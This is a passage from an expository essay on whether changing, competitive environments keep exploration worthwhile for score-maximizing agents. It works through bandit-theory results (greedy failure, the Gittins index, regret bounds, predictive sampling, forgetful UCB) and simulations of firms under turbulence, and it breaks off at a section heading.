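# Does a changing, competitive environment keep exploration valuable to optimizing agents?

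## The question and the basic model of exploration

Exploration means choosing an option for the information it may provide, even though another option has a higher expected immediate payoff. Exploitation means choosing the option that currently looks best. Both terms describe behaviour, whatever its motive. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the formal study of the trade-off to William Thompson, who was considering clinical trials in 1933. In a trial, a doctor must choose one of several treatments for the next patient while still learning which of them works. Economists have since applied the same mathematics to pricing, and computer scientists have applied it to advertising, network routing and game-playing programs.

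An agent that only maximizes its score has a reason to explore while it knows little about its environment. If the environment is fixed, that reason fades as the agent learns. But competitors keep changing their prices, strategies and products, so old knowledge becomes outdated and an agent that stops exploring falls behind. This reasoning leads to the claim that competing AI agents must stay curious because their rivals never stop changing.

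That "so" runs three questions together.

1. Does exploration pay? An agent in a changing, competitive environment may or may not earn more by continuing to explore than by settling down.
2. Does competition select agents that explore? Those that do may or may not be the ones that survive, grow or get copied.
3. Is the surviving exploration valued for itself, or is it only search in the service of another goal?

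Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. Suppose a market shifts so often that somebody has to keep testing new products. A firm might still do best by letting others run the tests and copying the winners, in which case the testing is valuable to the industry but the firms that do it go broke. Even if those firms survive, one that runs a laboratory for profit will close it when it stops being profitable. Such exploration is instrumental, meaning that the agent explores only as long as doing so serves another goal. Curiosity, in the sense relevant to the claim, is valuing novelty or learning for its own sake.

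### Bandits, regret and the greedy agent

The standard model is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an American nickname for the slot machine. A player faces several machines ("arms") with unknown payoffs and chooses one in each round. The player sees only what the chosen machine pays. In the simplest version, each machine has a fixed success rate.

A player chooses between two machines, one that pays a coin on 60% of pulls and one that pays a coin on 50%. A player who knew the rates would always pull the better machine. Regret is the payoff a player loses relative to a stated benchmark, which here is the player who knows the rates. Each pull of the worse machine costs 0.1 coins on average, so 100 such pulls give an expected regret of 10 coins. In a problem like this one, keeping regret low means pulling the worse machine rarely.

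A greedy agent always exploits. Suppose it tries each machine once and then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better machine fails on its single trial and the worse one succeeds. The better machine's average is then zero, and the worse machine's average can never fall to zero after one success, so the agent never goes back to the better machine. In at least one run out of five, the greedy agent stays with the wrong machine forever, which costs it about 100,000 coins over a million rounds. The agent would discover an overestimate by continuing to pull the machine, but when it underestimates a machine, it stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake.

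*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this failure of greedy choice to motivate deliberate exploration. The simplest remedy is to pull a random machine a small fraction of the time. In a more refined one, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, the agent adds a bonus to each machine's average payoff and pulls the machine with the highest sum. The bonus is large for machines the agent has seldom tried and shrinks as evidence about them builds up. Neither remedy requires the agent to value novelty for its own sake, and the bonus is included because it raises the total payoff.

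How much an agent loses by never exploring on purpose depends on the problem, and a greedy algorithm is sometimes the better choice. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) compares a greedy algorithm with an optimistic one across different numbers of arms and lengths of play. The optimistic algorithm does better when play goes on long enough, but the greedy one does better in a middle range of problems. When there are very many arms, choosing greedily among a random sample of them has near-optimal guarantees.

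Greedy choice can also fail in a way that looks less like bad luck. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who knows that demand follows one of two curves, but not which one. In one of their examples, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The curves cross at a price of 1, where the chance is one half either way. If the seller gives the second curve a probability of two thirds, the price that maximizes expected profit on the next customer is exactly 1. At that price, neither a sale nor a refusal is evidence for either curve, so the seller learns nothing and keeps charging 1. Whichever curve is true, the seller permanently loses between 6% and 8% of the expected profit per customer that a seller who knew the true curve would make.

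### How much exploration a fixed environment needs

So some exploration is usually worthwhile. The Gittins index, which John Gittins published in the 1970s, is the classic answer to how much an agent should explore if it discounts the future, meaning that it gives later payoffs less weight. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) summarize the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

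They introduce the index with boxes rather than slot machines. An agent holds an open box containing 10 and may pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes. The first contains 14 with probability one half and otherwise nothing; the second contains 18 with probability one fifth and otherwise nothing. The agent can keep the contents of only one box. Opening a closed box can be better than stopping, because the agent still has the 10 if the box is empty. A naive agent overlooks this and stops, because it compares its 10 with what each closed box is worth alone, net of the fee, which is 6 for the first and 2.6 for the second. A box's index is the amount in hand at which the expected gain from opening the box equals the fee. The index is 12 for the first box, since half of (14 − 12) is 1, and 13 for the second, since a fifth of (18 − 13) is 1. The best plan is to open the box with the highest index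 if that index exceeds the amount in hand, and then repeat the comparison. Here the agent should start with the second box, even though it is less likely to contain anything. It then expects 11.4, against 11.3 if it starts with the first box and 10 if it stops at once.

A slot machine's index works in the same way. It is the guaranteed payment per round that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that payment permanently and playing the machine with the option to switch to the payment later. An untried machine's index is higher than the average payout the agent expects, and the difference is the value of what the agent might learn. This difference shrinks as the agent gathers evidence, because each new result changes its estimate less. If the agent's beliefs are equivalent to having seen one success and one failure, it estimates the success rate at 1/2, and one more success raises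 the estimate to 2/3. If they are equivalent to having seen a hundred of each, one more success raises the estimate only from 0.500 to about 0.502.

An agent that discounts future rewards may even stop exploring before it knows the truth. Harrison and Keskin's paper cites the economist Michael Rothschild's 1974 result that a seller who experiments optimally and discounts future profit may never learn the true demand. The seller stops experimenting once learning more would cost more than it would bring in.

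An agent that counts every payoff equally never quite reaches that point. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins established the baseline for this case in 1985. They considered any learner that does tolerably well on every problem of this type, meaning that the number of times it chooses worse options grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds, T. Such a learner has to try each worse option at least about ln T / KL times in T rounds, and good algorithms come close to that number.

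KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily an observer can tell two probability distributions apart from samples. With p for the worse option's success rate and q for the best option's, it is

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

In the example, p is 0.5 and q is 0.6. Each failure of the worse machine is evidence that its rate is 0.5 rather than 0.6, with a weight of ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.223. Each success is evidence for 0.6, with a weight of 0.182. Failures and successes are equally common, so the net gain is about 0.0204 per pull. At that rate, the learner needs about 49 pulls to shift the odds between the two hypotheses by a factor of 2.7.

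The logarithm comes from weighing a small risk against a long future. Suppose the learner has pulled the worse machine n times and is thinking of dropping it. A machine slightly better than 0.6 could have produced the same results, though with a likelihood smaller by a factor of roughly e^(−n·KL). If the machine is that good, the learner who drops it loses some reward in every remaining round, for a total loss proportional to T. To limit this risk, the learner must keep pulling the machine until the factor falls to about 1/T, which takes about ln T / KL pulls.

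Under the formula, the learner picks the worse of the two machines about 340 times in the first 1,000 rounds and only about 680 times in the first million, so half of its exploring happens in the first thousand rounds. It tries the worse machine about once in 20 rounds around round 1,000, and about once in 20,000 around round 1,000,000. It never stops exploring, but an observer could watch for a long time without seeing it explore.

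These figures are illustrative, because the formula describes the limit of very long play. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, show that regret at first grows almost linearly, while the learner is still choosing among the options more or less evenly. The logarithmic pattern appears only in a final stage that many applications may never reach. They also tested Thompson's own method, in which the agent picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far, on a problem with six options and low success rates. Its regret stayed well below the supposed lower bound unless T was extremely large. The exact numbers at 1,000 rounds are therefore unreliable, but the fading itself is well supported.

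### Where change comes from

Both results assume that an option doesn't change while the agent leaves it alone. Competition violates this assumption, but other things do too, so it helps to distinguish three sources of change.

Outside events, such as a change in the weather or a new regulation, alter payoffs regardless of what the agent does, whereas rivals may adapt in response to the agent. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi illustrate the difference with a rigged casino. One owner fixes every future payout before the gambler arrives, while another watches the gambler and sets each payout accordingly. Regret compares the gambler's winnings with what he would have won by always playing one machine. This comparison is hard to interpret with the second owner, who would have set different payouts for a gambler who always played that machine.

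The remaining source is the agent's own effect on its data. The seller stuck at a price of 1 faced stable demand and no competitor, but the price it chose kept it from learning more about demand. Under competition, this can happen through customers, because a firm that loses users to a rival also loses what it would have learned from them.

Change does not always give a reason to explore. In *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023), Liu, Kuang and Van Roy describe an option whose success rate jumps at random between 0 and 1 every round. No player could distinguish this option from a fair coin.

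### Exploring and being unpredictable

Rivals also give an agent a reason to be unpredictable, even when varying its behaviour teaches it nothing. In rock-paper-scissors, the sensible way to play against a skilled opponent is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, so that the opponent cannot predict the next one. The player already knows every payoff, so it does not randomize to learn them.

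Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that if the gambler in the rigged casino follows any fixed rule, an owner who knows the rule can predict the next choice and make that machine lose. The gambler's regret, measured against the best single machine, is then at least half a coin per round, however long the game lasts. A gambler who randomizes can "surprise" the owner, which is enough to bring the average regret per round toward zero.

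Exp3, the algorithm they present for this setting, picks a machine at random, favouring those that have done well so far. Randomizing hides the gambler's next move and also provides data on machines the gambler would otherwise neglect. If the gambler could see after each round what every machine would have paid, there would be no reason to explore, but the gambler would still need to randomize to hide the next move. So a competitor that keeps varying its play for years may only be hiding its next move, and the variation alone is not evidence that exploration is valuable.

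### The Red Queen and the eight cases

In Red Queen dynamics, competitors must keep adapting to hold their relative position. The biologist Leigh Van Valen named the idea, in a hypothesis about evolution, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The claim about AI agents draws on this idea, which leaves open whether continual adaptation involves any exploration.

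Eight cases bear on whether a changing, competitive environment keeps exploration valuable, each for a different reason. Bandit theory with changing payoffs is the cleanest test of whether exploration is worthwhile, because a theorist can vary the pace of change while holding everything else constant. Research on simulated firms and Formula One teams applies the same question to organizations, using both a model and a record of real competitors.

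Competition between two platforms for the same users adds a rival that can take away an agent's customers and the data they provide. A tournament between learning strategies adds the option of copying, the obvious way to benefit from exploration without doing any. Both cases concern selection as much as payoff. So does the evolution of bacteria and viruses against each other, where biologists can watch the two adapt although nobody would call either curious.

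Novelty search, an algorithm from evolutionary computation, is the nearest thing to a built-in preference for novelty. It rewards behaviour for differing from earlier behaviour, regardless of progress toward the goal, and its best-known test is a maze where heading straight for the exit leads into dead ends. Programs and game-playing agents trained against changing opponents are the closest match to the AI agents in the claim, because their developers deliberately use competition to keep them learning. The theory of goals addresses a question the other cases leave open, which is whether an agent that explores only to further its goals would have any reason to keep something like boredom or curiosity once it could plan its exploration directly.

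## When changing payoffs make exploration worth its cost

When payoffs are fixed, an agent has less reason to explore as it learns. Changes in payoffs give it something new to learn, but also shorten the time a discovery stays useful. A shop that tests a new price today gains little if demand will be different tomorrow. A changing environment can therefore justify more exploration or less, and an example with two coins shows both.

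### A coin that is not worth testing

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) describes a player who tosses one of two coins in each round and wins a dollar for heads. The player knows that the safe coin lands heads 99% of the time. The mystery coin comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. After each round, there is a 99% chance that a dealer secretly swaps the mystery coin for a new one from the bag.

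A single toss reveals which kind of coin the mystery coin is. If it lands heads, the same coin is still there in the next round with probability 0.01. Otherwise it is replaced by a new one that is equally likely to land heads or tails, so the chance of heads is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. The player should therefore go back to the safe coin even after the best possible result. Since no result would change what the player does next, the test has no value, and it costs 49 cents on average, so the best player never tosses the mystery coin.

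Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, does much worse. It draws one plausible success rate for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. The draw for the safe coin is always 0.99. The draw for the mystery coin is 1 at least 49.5% of the time, whatever has happened so far, because a new coin arrives with probability 0.99 and half of the new coins always land heads. Thompson sampling therefore tosses the mystery coin in at least 49.5% of rounds and wins at most 50.5% of those tosses. Its average income is at most 0.495 × 0.505 + 0.505 × 0.99, or just under 75 cents a round.

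More experience would not help, because the beliefs behind these draws are already correct. The algorithm goes wrong because it responds to uncertainty about the mystery coin without accounting for what Liu and colleagues call information durability, which is how long an observation stays useful for predicting future payoffs. They also describe a version with many mystery coins, 99% of them losers, in which Thompson sampling earns at most 2 cents a round while the safe coin still pays 99 cents.

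### How fast is too fast

The coin example is an extreme case. The following calculation, which does not come from Liu and colleagues, extends it to find when exploration is worth its cost.

Let the safe coin pay s per round on average, with s above 1/2, and let the dealer swap the mystery coin with probability q after each round. A player who tries a fresh mystery coin should toss it until it first lands tails. Half the time, that happens at once. Otherwise the player has found a winner, and each later toss lands tails with probability q/2, since the dealer must swap the coin and the new one must be a loser. A run of heads then lasts 2/q tosses on average. Only half of all trials begin such a run, so the average trial brings 1/q wins in 1 + 1/q tosses, counting the losing toss that ends it. That is 1/(1 + q) per toss, and the trial beats the safe coin only if

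s < 1/(1 + q).

A safe coin that pays 0.99 is worth leaving only if q is below about 0.0101, which means that a mystery coin stays on the table for an average of about 99 rounds or more. With a safe payoff of 0.8, the limit is q = 0.25. At q = 0.3, just above this limit, a player who knew that the mystery coin had just landed heads would toss it, because it would win again with probability 0.85. But the player would lose more by searching for such a coin than they would gain from finding it.

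One trial is enough unless the dealer sometimes swaps the coin, in which case the player has reason to try again. After a loss, the player returns to the safe coin, and the chance that the other coin is now a winner rises back toward one half until another trial is worthwhile. The table gives the best plan for a safe payoff of 0.8. Only the first toss of each trial counts as exploration, because once the coin has landed heads, tossing it again has the higher expected payoff.

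| Swap probability q | Best wait after a loss | Frequency of exploratory tosses | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no second trial | one toss in all | 0.900 |
| 0.001 | 127 rounds | one in 248 rounds | 0.894 |
| 0.01 | 41 rounds | one in 76 rounds | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 14 rounds | one in 23 rounds | 0.834 |
| 0.2 | 14 rounds | one in 20 rounds | 0.808 |
| 0.25 or more | no trial at all | never | 0.800 |

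A steady rate of change can keep a score-maximizing agent exploring forever, but a somewhat higher rate can make it stop. The agent explores most often at a swap probability of about 0.2, just below the rate at which exploration stops being worthwhile, and there it gains less than a cent per round from exploring. At a swap probability of 0.001, it explores far less often but gains more than nine cents per round. How often the agent explores is therefore a poor guide to how much it gains from exploring.

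The example also favors exploration, because a single toss reveals the coin completely. If the player needed ten noisy tosses to recognize a winning coin, the limit would be a lower rate of change.

### Predictive sampling

Liu and colleagues propose predictive sampling, an algorithm that accounts for durability. Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for the current round, whereas predictive sampling draws a plausible sequence of all future payoffs. It then computes each option's expected payoff now as if that future were certain, and picks the option with the highest result.

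When payoffs are fixed, an endless record of future results would reveal each option's true success rate, so the two algorithms behave identically. But when the dealer swaps the mystery coin almost every round, future tosses reveal almost nothing about the current one. The mystery coin's computed payoff stays near one half and never exceeds 0.755, so predictive sampling always tosses the safe coin.

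The algorithm comes with a regret bound. For K options with payoffs between 0 and 1, over T rounds, it is

regret ≤ √(½ · K · T · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T)).

Here Δ_t is the predictive information of round t, or how much someone who had already seen every option's earlier payoffs would learn about later payoffs from that round's payoffs. The benchmark is an imaginary player who picks the best option based on all future payoffs, without seeing the current ones.

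If payoffs are fixed, the sum of the Δ terms cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about the payoff rates. If that uncertainty is finite, regret grows no faster than √T and becomes negligible per round. If payoffs keep changing, new information enters in every round, so both the sum and regret can grow in proportion to T. Liu and colleagues prove that in some such environments every agent's regret grows this fast. But if the dealer swaps the coin after every round, every Δ is zero and so is the bound. The imaginary player learns nothing from the future either and also chooses the safe coin.

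This guarantee is least informative when the choice is hardest. For a safe coin that pays 0.9, q must be above 0.85 for the bound to prove that predictive sampling beats Thompson sampling. By the formula above, exploring stops being worthwhile once q reaches 0.11, so the proof covers only cases in which the agent shouldn't explore at all.

For slower change, the evidence comes from simulations. In one, by Liu and colleagues, both too little and too much exploration reduced earnings. Agents chose between an option that paid 0.65 on average and fluctuated quickly, and one that paid 0.55 on average and drifted slowly. A version of Thompson sampling that ignored change explored least and gradually abandoned the slow option. Several algorithms designed for changing payoffs kept choosing the slow option often, whether or not it was paying well. Predictive sampling chose it less often than they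 did, mostly when it was paying well, and earned the most.

Predictive sampling had an advantage in these tests because the simulated agent knew how fast each option drifted. A firm facing real rivals would have to estimate that rate. Liu and colleagues also concede that they have no rigorous definition of information durability. In one of their examples, an option's payoff has no noise and changes at regular intervals, and predictive sampling explores about equally whether the intervals are long or short.

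### Counting the changes

An agent that doesn't know how its environment changes can still protect itself by forgetting. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse two ways of doing so. Both modify UCB (short for upper confidence bound), a version of the optimistic algorithm with its bonus for seldom-tried options. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last τ rounds and picks the option with the highest value of

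average payoff in the window + B √(ξ ln τ / N),

where B is the largest possible payoff, ξ is a constant that sets the size of the bonus, and N is the number of times the agent chose the option within the window. Once the agent stops choosing an option, its old results drop out of the window, N falls and the bonus rises until the agent tries the option again. Discounted UCB does the same more smoothly, by giving each result less weight as it ages.

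Garivier and Moulines tested the two forgetful versions of UCB against ordinary UCB on three options over 10,000 rounds. The first option paid off 50% of the time and the second 30%. The third paid off 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it paid off 90% of the time. Ordinary UCB detected the improvement quickly because its estimate of the third option was still uncertain. After round 5,000, it took a very long time to return to the first option. The two forgetful versions adjusted much faster.

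Their benchmark is a player who always knows which option is currently best and switches with it. If payoffs change Υ times in T rounds, sliding-window UCB chooses any given option while it is inferior at most about

C · T ln τ / τ + τ Υ + (ln τ)²

times, where C depends mainly on how far the option falls short of the best one. The first term is the cost of routine testing, a few tries in every window. The second is the cost of being misled after each change, for up to τ rounds, until the old results have left the window. A long window saves on testing and a short one limits the damage from changes.

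If the number of changes is fixed, the best window is longer when play lasts longer. For two changes and payoffs between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines' formula gives a window of about 430 rounds when play lasts 10,000 rounds, and about 5,300 when it lasts a million. As play lengthens, the share of rounds spent on routine testing falls toward zero.

If the payoffs instead change at a steady rate r per round, the best window no longer depends on how long play lasts. It is about 43 rounds when payoffs change once every hundred rounds and about 610 when they change once every ten thousand. Inferior choices are then limited to a constant share of all rounds, on the order of √(r ln(1/r)). Because this is an upper limit and includes rounds spent exploiting an outdated average, it shows only that steady change can sustain exploration. In the coin example, exploration continues forever at q = 0.2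 but never starts at q = 0.25.

Garivier and Moulines also prove a lower bound that gives the clearest reason for exploring more than a fixed environment would require. They take an agent with regret R over T rounds in a fixed environment, divide those rounds into stretches, and make an inferior option the best one during a single stretch. An agent that seldom tries that option will probably not notice the change before the stretch ends, so its regret in the changed environment is at least of the order of T/R.

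Ordinary UCB keeps its regret R near ln T when payoffs are fixed, which is about 14 over a million rounds, but it can lose on the order of 70,000 if they change. No agent can keep its regret below the order of √T, or 1,000, in both environments. These figures ignore constants, but including them would not remove the difference in scale. The mere possibility of change therefore raises the regret an agent must accept for safety from the order of ln T to √T. That is still a small share of the million rounds, and the share shrinks as play goes on.

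### Drifting payoffs and hostile opponents

Counting changes makes little sense when payoffs drift slightly in every round, so Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi measured the total size of the changes. Their variation budget, V, is the sum over all rounds of the largest movement in any option's average payoff. Regret is again measured against a player who always picks the currently best option. According to Min and Russo's *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023), the regret an agent can achieve over T rounds is of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

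If V stays fixed while T grows, the loss per round falls toward zero. If payoffs move by v in every round, the loss per round scales as the cube root of v. Making the drift a thousand times slower therefore reduces the loss per round only tenfold, so even slow drift causes substantial losses.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi's algorithm restarts Exp3 at regular intervals. Exp3, the randomized algorithm for the rigged casino, has regret at most of the order of √(K T ln K) even when an opponent sets every payout. But this regret is measured against the best single machine over the whole game, which can be a low standard. Suppose one machine pays a coin every round for a thousand rounds while another pays nothing, and then they switch roles for the next thousand. Either machine alone pays an average of half a coin per round. A player who also averages half a coin has no regret, though one who followed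 the changes would earn nearly twice as much.

A variant called Exp3.S competes with the player who follows the changes. Garivier and Moulines quote its bound as

2 √(e − 1) · √(K T (Υ ln(KT) + e)),

where e is about 2.718 and Υ is again the number of changes. For two machines, a million rounds and ten changes, this comes to about 45,000 coins, or 4.5% of the most a player could win. With one change in every hundred rounds, it comes to about 1.4 million. No player can lose more than a million coins in a million rounds, so the guarantee has become empty.

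### What a regret guarantee leaves open

These theorems are about particular algorithms that happen to explore, so they do not prove that an agent in a changing environment should explore. An upper bound limits how far such an algorithm can fall behind a benchmark, but does not compare it with an agent that does not explore. A lower bound like Garivier and Moulines' shows that an agent that explores too little will do badly in *some* changing environment, but the agent may not be in that environment.

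A benchmark can also rely on information that no agent could learn. Suppose the dealer swaps the mystery coin after every round and the safe coin pays 0.6. A player who could see the current mystery coin would win for certain half the time and take the safe coin otherwise, for an average of 0.8. Measured against that player, an agent that always takes the safe coin loses 0.2 per round forever. Exploration can't reduce this loss, because each toss of the mystery coin pays 0.1 less on average than the safe coin and teaches the agent nothing about the next mystery coin. Measured against a benchmark based only on past payoffs, the same agent has no regret.

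In some environments, an agent must keep learning but doesn't need to explore. Min and Russo give the example of a small trader who divides money among several stocks. He sees every stock's closing price whether or not he bought it, and his trades are too small to move the market. In problems like this, a greedy agent does at least as well as Thompson sampling, however much the prices change.

### Which changes matter

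Even when an agent does have to explore, many changes are irrelevant to it. Min and Russo show that the cost of a changing environment depends on how often the identity of the best option changes. If that happens once in every τ_eff rounds on average, Thompson sampling's regret per round is at most of the order of

σ √(K / τ_eff),

where σ measures the noise in the payoffs and K is the number of options. They also construct a problem in which no algorithm can do much better.

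Min and Russo give the example of a website that compares two versions of a page. Outside events raise and lower the results of both versions together, while the difference between the versions changes slowly. In one simulated run of 1,000 rounds, payoffs fluctuated wildly, but the better version changed only five times. The regret of the algorithms they tested hardly depended on the speed of the shared fluctuations, but it did depend on how fast the difference between the versions changed. Similarly, if a rival lowers the profit on all of a firm's products equally, the firm earns less but gains no reason to test other products.

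News recommendation comes closer to endless exploration. Min and Russo examined records from Yahoo's front page, where editors kept a pool of 19 to 25 articles and each article stayed for 17.9 hours on average. Past articles give the website a good idea of how popular a new one is likely to be, but it has to show the new article to find out whether it will attract clicks. In a simplified model with 25 slots, editors replace one of the articles about every 43 minutes, but the best article changes only about every ten hours because most newcomers are not the best. The website therefore has enough time to benefit from finding a good article, and new ones keep arriving to be tested.

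When the best option changes too quickly to follow, Min and Russo recommend aiming lower, which they call satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon. The agent might aim for the best plan with only a few switches, or keep an option until it falls short of the best by more than a set amount. Such a plan earns a little less than perfect tracking would, but the agent needs much less information to carry it out, and so usually explores less.

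### A fixed environment that never runs out

An agent can also have a permanent reason to explore in an environment that never changes. Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024), in *Exploration Unbound*, imagine a student who wants to learn the digits of π from an unscrupulous teacher. Each day, the student may recite as many digits as he likes. If they are all correct, the teacher pays him an amount that grows with the length of the sequence. If he makes any mistake, he pays a fine that also grows with the length.

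In the formal version, the hidden sequence consists of random positive whole numbers with an average of τ (here a property of the sequence, not a window). A correct sequence of length k earns α^k, where α is greater than 1, and a wrong one loses (α + 1)/(τ − 1) times α^(k−1). Suppose α = 2, τ = 4, and the agent already knows enough of the sequence to earn 100 a round. If it guesses one number further, it has a 1/4 chance of earning 200 and otherwise loses 100. The average guess therefore loses 25, which is 125 worse than repeating the known sequence. Finding the next number takes four guesses on average, so the agent gives up about 500 while searching. It then earns 200 a round instead of 100 and makes up the difference in five rounds.

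The agent then faces the same decision with every amount doubled, so the search is as worthwhile as before. Arumugam and colleagues prove that an agent that ever stops exploring is not optimal. Always exploring isn't optimal either, because the agent loses money on average at every level and never uses what it has learned. Both results assume the agent gives later payoffs only slightly less weight than earlier ones.

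They conjecture but do not prove that in a very long game the best agent exploits with a probability close to (α + 1)/(α + τ). With these numbers that is one half, so the agent would keep exploring in half of its rounds indefinitely. For games of finite length, they state that the best policy explores with the same probability in every round. This can hold only among agents that ignore how many rounds are left, because an agent that explores in the last round has no later round in which to use what it finds.

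The result depends on payoffs that grow without limit. Arumugam and colleagues point out that when payoffs are bounded and the future is discounted, an agent that once has good reason to exploit will keep exploiting. Repeating a known action teaches it nothing, so it faces the same choice the next day with the same knowledge. They suggest that a language model looking for better answers to a user's prompt is in a position like the student's, because there is always another answer to try. That is true, but the value of those answers to the user is probably limited. If the best possible answer is only slightly better than the current one, the search will at some point take more effort than the improvement is worth.

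## Simulated firms and Formula One teams under changing conditions

Management writers often advise firms to explore more when their environment becomes turbulent. The organization theorist James March gave the academic version of this advice in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), which established the two terms in research on firms. He warned that a firm spends resources on experiments without gaining much from them if it only explores, and can get stuck in a mediocre routine if it only exploits. He also concluded that outside change "makes adaptation essential" but "makes learning from experience difficult", though later writers mostly repeated the point about adaptation.

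Posen and Levinthal (2012), in *Chasing a Moving Target*, tested the advice on simulated firms. Each firm chooses one of ten options, such as products or policies, in each of 500 periods. The payoff is 1 for a success and -1 for a failure. The success rates come from a Beta(2,2) distribution, a hump-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so most options are mediocre and a few are very good or very bad. Every period has the same chance of a shock, which Posen and Levinthal set at values from 0 to 32%. A shock redraws each option's success rate with probability one half. An option therefore keeps its rate for an average of 200 periods when the chance of a shock is 1%, and 25 periods when it is 8%.

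A firm starts with the belief that every option succeeds half the time. Once it has tried an option, its belief is the average of all the results it has had from that option. It then picks each option with a probability proportional to

e^(10 × belief / τ),

a rule known as softmax. The number τ is the firm's search intensity. If a firm believes that one option succeeds 80% of the time and another 70%, it prefers the first by odds of about 55 to 1 when τ is 0.25, but by less than 3 to 1 when τ is 1.

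In a fixed environment, the best search intensity was 0.56. Firms with a τ of 0.5 succeeded in 78% of periods. Those with a τ of 1 switched options about every second period and ended with the most accurate beliefs, but they earned less because they made little use of what they knew.

### Two effects of turbulence

Turbulence makes a firm's existing knowledge less accurate, so the firm gives up less by trying something else, but whatever it learns next will also stay accurate for less time. Posen and Levinthal measured both effects by freezing some firms' beliefs at period 400 and comparing them at period 500 with the beliefs of firms that had kept learning. As the chance of a shock rose from zero to 1%, old knowledge decayed much faster and continued learning added more. When shocks were more likely than that, both effects levelled off and then weakened, because firms knew little that a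 shock could make obsolete and could learn little that would last.

As shocks became more likely, the best search intensity rose while they were still very rare, then fell over most of the range. March had tested only one level of turbulence, 2%, where Posen and Levinthal agree that it is best to explore more than in a fixed environment. They also found that the choice of search intensity mattered most when the chance of a shock was about 0.5%, and progressively less at higher levels. Above 32%, it hardly affected earnings.

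### Switching without deciding to

Posen and Levinthal also found that turbulence makes firms switch options more often even if their search intensity stays the same. A firm judges each option by its average over the option's whole history, which mixes good periods with bad ones, so its beliefs about different options move closer together. Suppose an option succeeds 80% of the time for a hundred trials and 40% of the time for the next hundred. The firm's belief falls from 0.8 to 0.6. With a τ of 0.5, the odds that it chooses that option over one it rates at 0.5 fall from about 400:1 to about 7:1. In the simulation, the variance of a firm's beliefs across the ten options was nearly a third lower with an 8% chance of a shock than in a fixed environment.

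A firm that tries more things in turbulent times may therefore just have lost confidence in the option it used to prefer. Posen and Levinthal call this switching a bias toward action, and it is not evidence that exploration has become more valuable. *Cautious Exploitation*, a paper in *Organization Science*, is more favourable to search that arises this way. It reports that in many settings firms adapt well if they revise their beliefs slowly and nearly always exploit, and that changes in belief prompt useful search more effectively than a deliberate policy of exploring.

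Firms can also switch too little. In a further experiment, Posen and Levinthal held the chance of a shock at 5% and let shocks improve the options on average. Firms took their rising income as proof that their current favourite was exceptional and neglected other options that had also improved. The best search intensity was therefore higher than under neutral shocks, and it was lower when shocks made the options worse on average.

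### Firms that forget

The firms in this simulation never discard old results. LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014) object in *Pack Light on the Move* that these firms cannot learn effectively in a changing environment. Suppose a firm has tried an option 200 times with 160 successes, and a shock then lowers the option's success rate from 80% to 30%. The firm would need about 300 more trials before its estimate of that rate fell to 50%. They also object that 500 periods are too few for the simulation to settle into a steady state.

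The simulated firms follow a forgetting rule that does not require knowing how often shocks occur. Once a firm has tried its current option at least 30 times, it splits the results into an earlier and a later half, compares their success rates, and deletes the earlier half with a probability equal to the difference. For example, if the option succeeded 80% of the time in the earlier half and 50% in the later half, the firm deletes the earlier half with probability 0.3. In a fuller version of the rule, each deletion also resets the firm's belief to one half for every option it has not tried since the last deletion. The basic rule helps a firm abandon an option that has become bad, and the fuller version also helps it return to options it has neglected.

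Forgetting itself causes some search. Even if nothing has changed, two sets of 15 results from an option with an 80% success rate differ by about 12 percentage points on average, so the firm sometimes deletes good evidence by mistake. In a fixed environment, firms that forget therefore do best with a lower search intensity. Over 5,000 periods, the best value was 0.48 for the original firms, 0.36 for those with the basic rule and 0.24 for those with the fuller one. Over 500 periods, the best values were 0.56, 0.45 and 0.40. When all three kinds of firm used a τ of 0.5, they earned about the same in the long run, between 0.60 and 0.61 per period.

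Forgetting helped firms considerably in a changing environment. With a τ of 0.5, the original firms' long-run earnings fell to about 0.2 per period when the chance of a shock was 0.5%, and to almost nothing at 32%, no better than choosing at random. These firms had come to rate the ten options so similarly that they moved among them with little preference. Firms with either forgetting rule did better at every positive level of turbulence. Those with the fuller rule did best in the long run, and their beliefs about the options stayed distinct under heavy turbulence. Much of the flattening that Posen and Levinthal observed may therefore come from averaging over outdated results, although LiCalzi and Marchiori found some flattening in all three kinds of firm over 500 periods.

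Over 5,000 periods, the best search intensity fell steadily as the chance of a shock rose from 0.5% to 32%. LiCalzi and Marchiori call the inverted U a "visual artefact" because it appears only when the curve includes the point for a fixed environment. But that point is needed to judge whether change renews exploration. If the best search intensity is lower in a fixed environment than at 0.5%, some change calls for more intense search than no change does. LiCalzi and Marchiori tested no shock probabilities between zero and 0.5%, so a peak may lie there.

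### Shorter searches, but more of them

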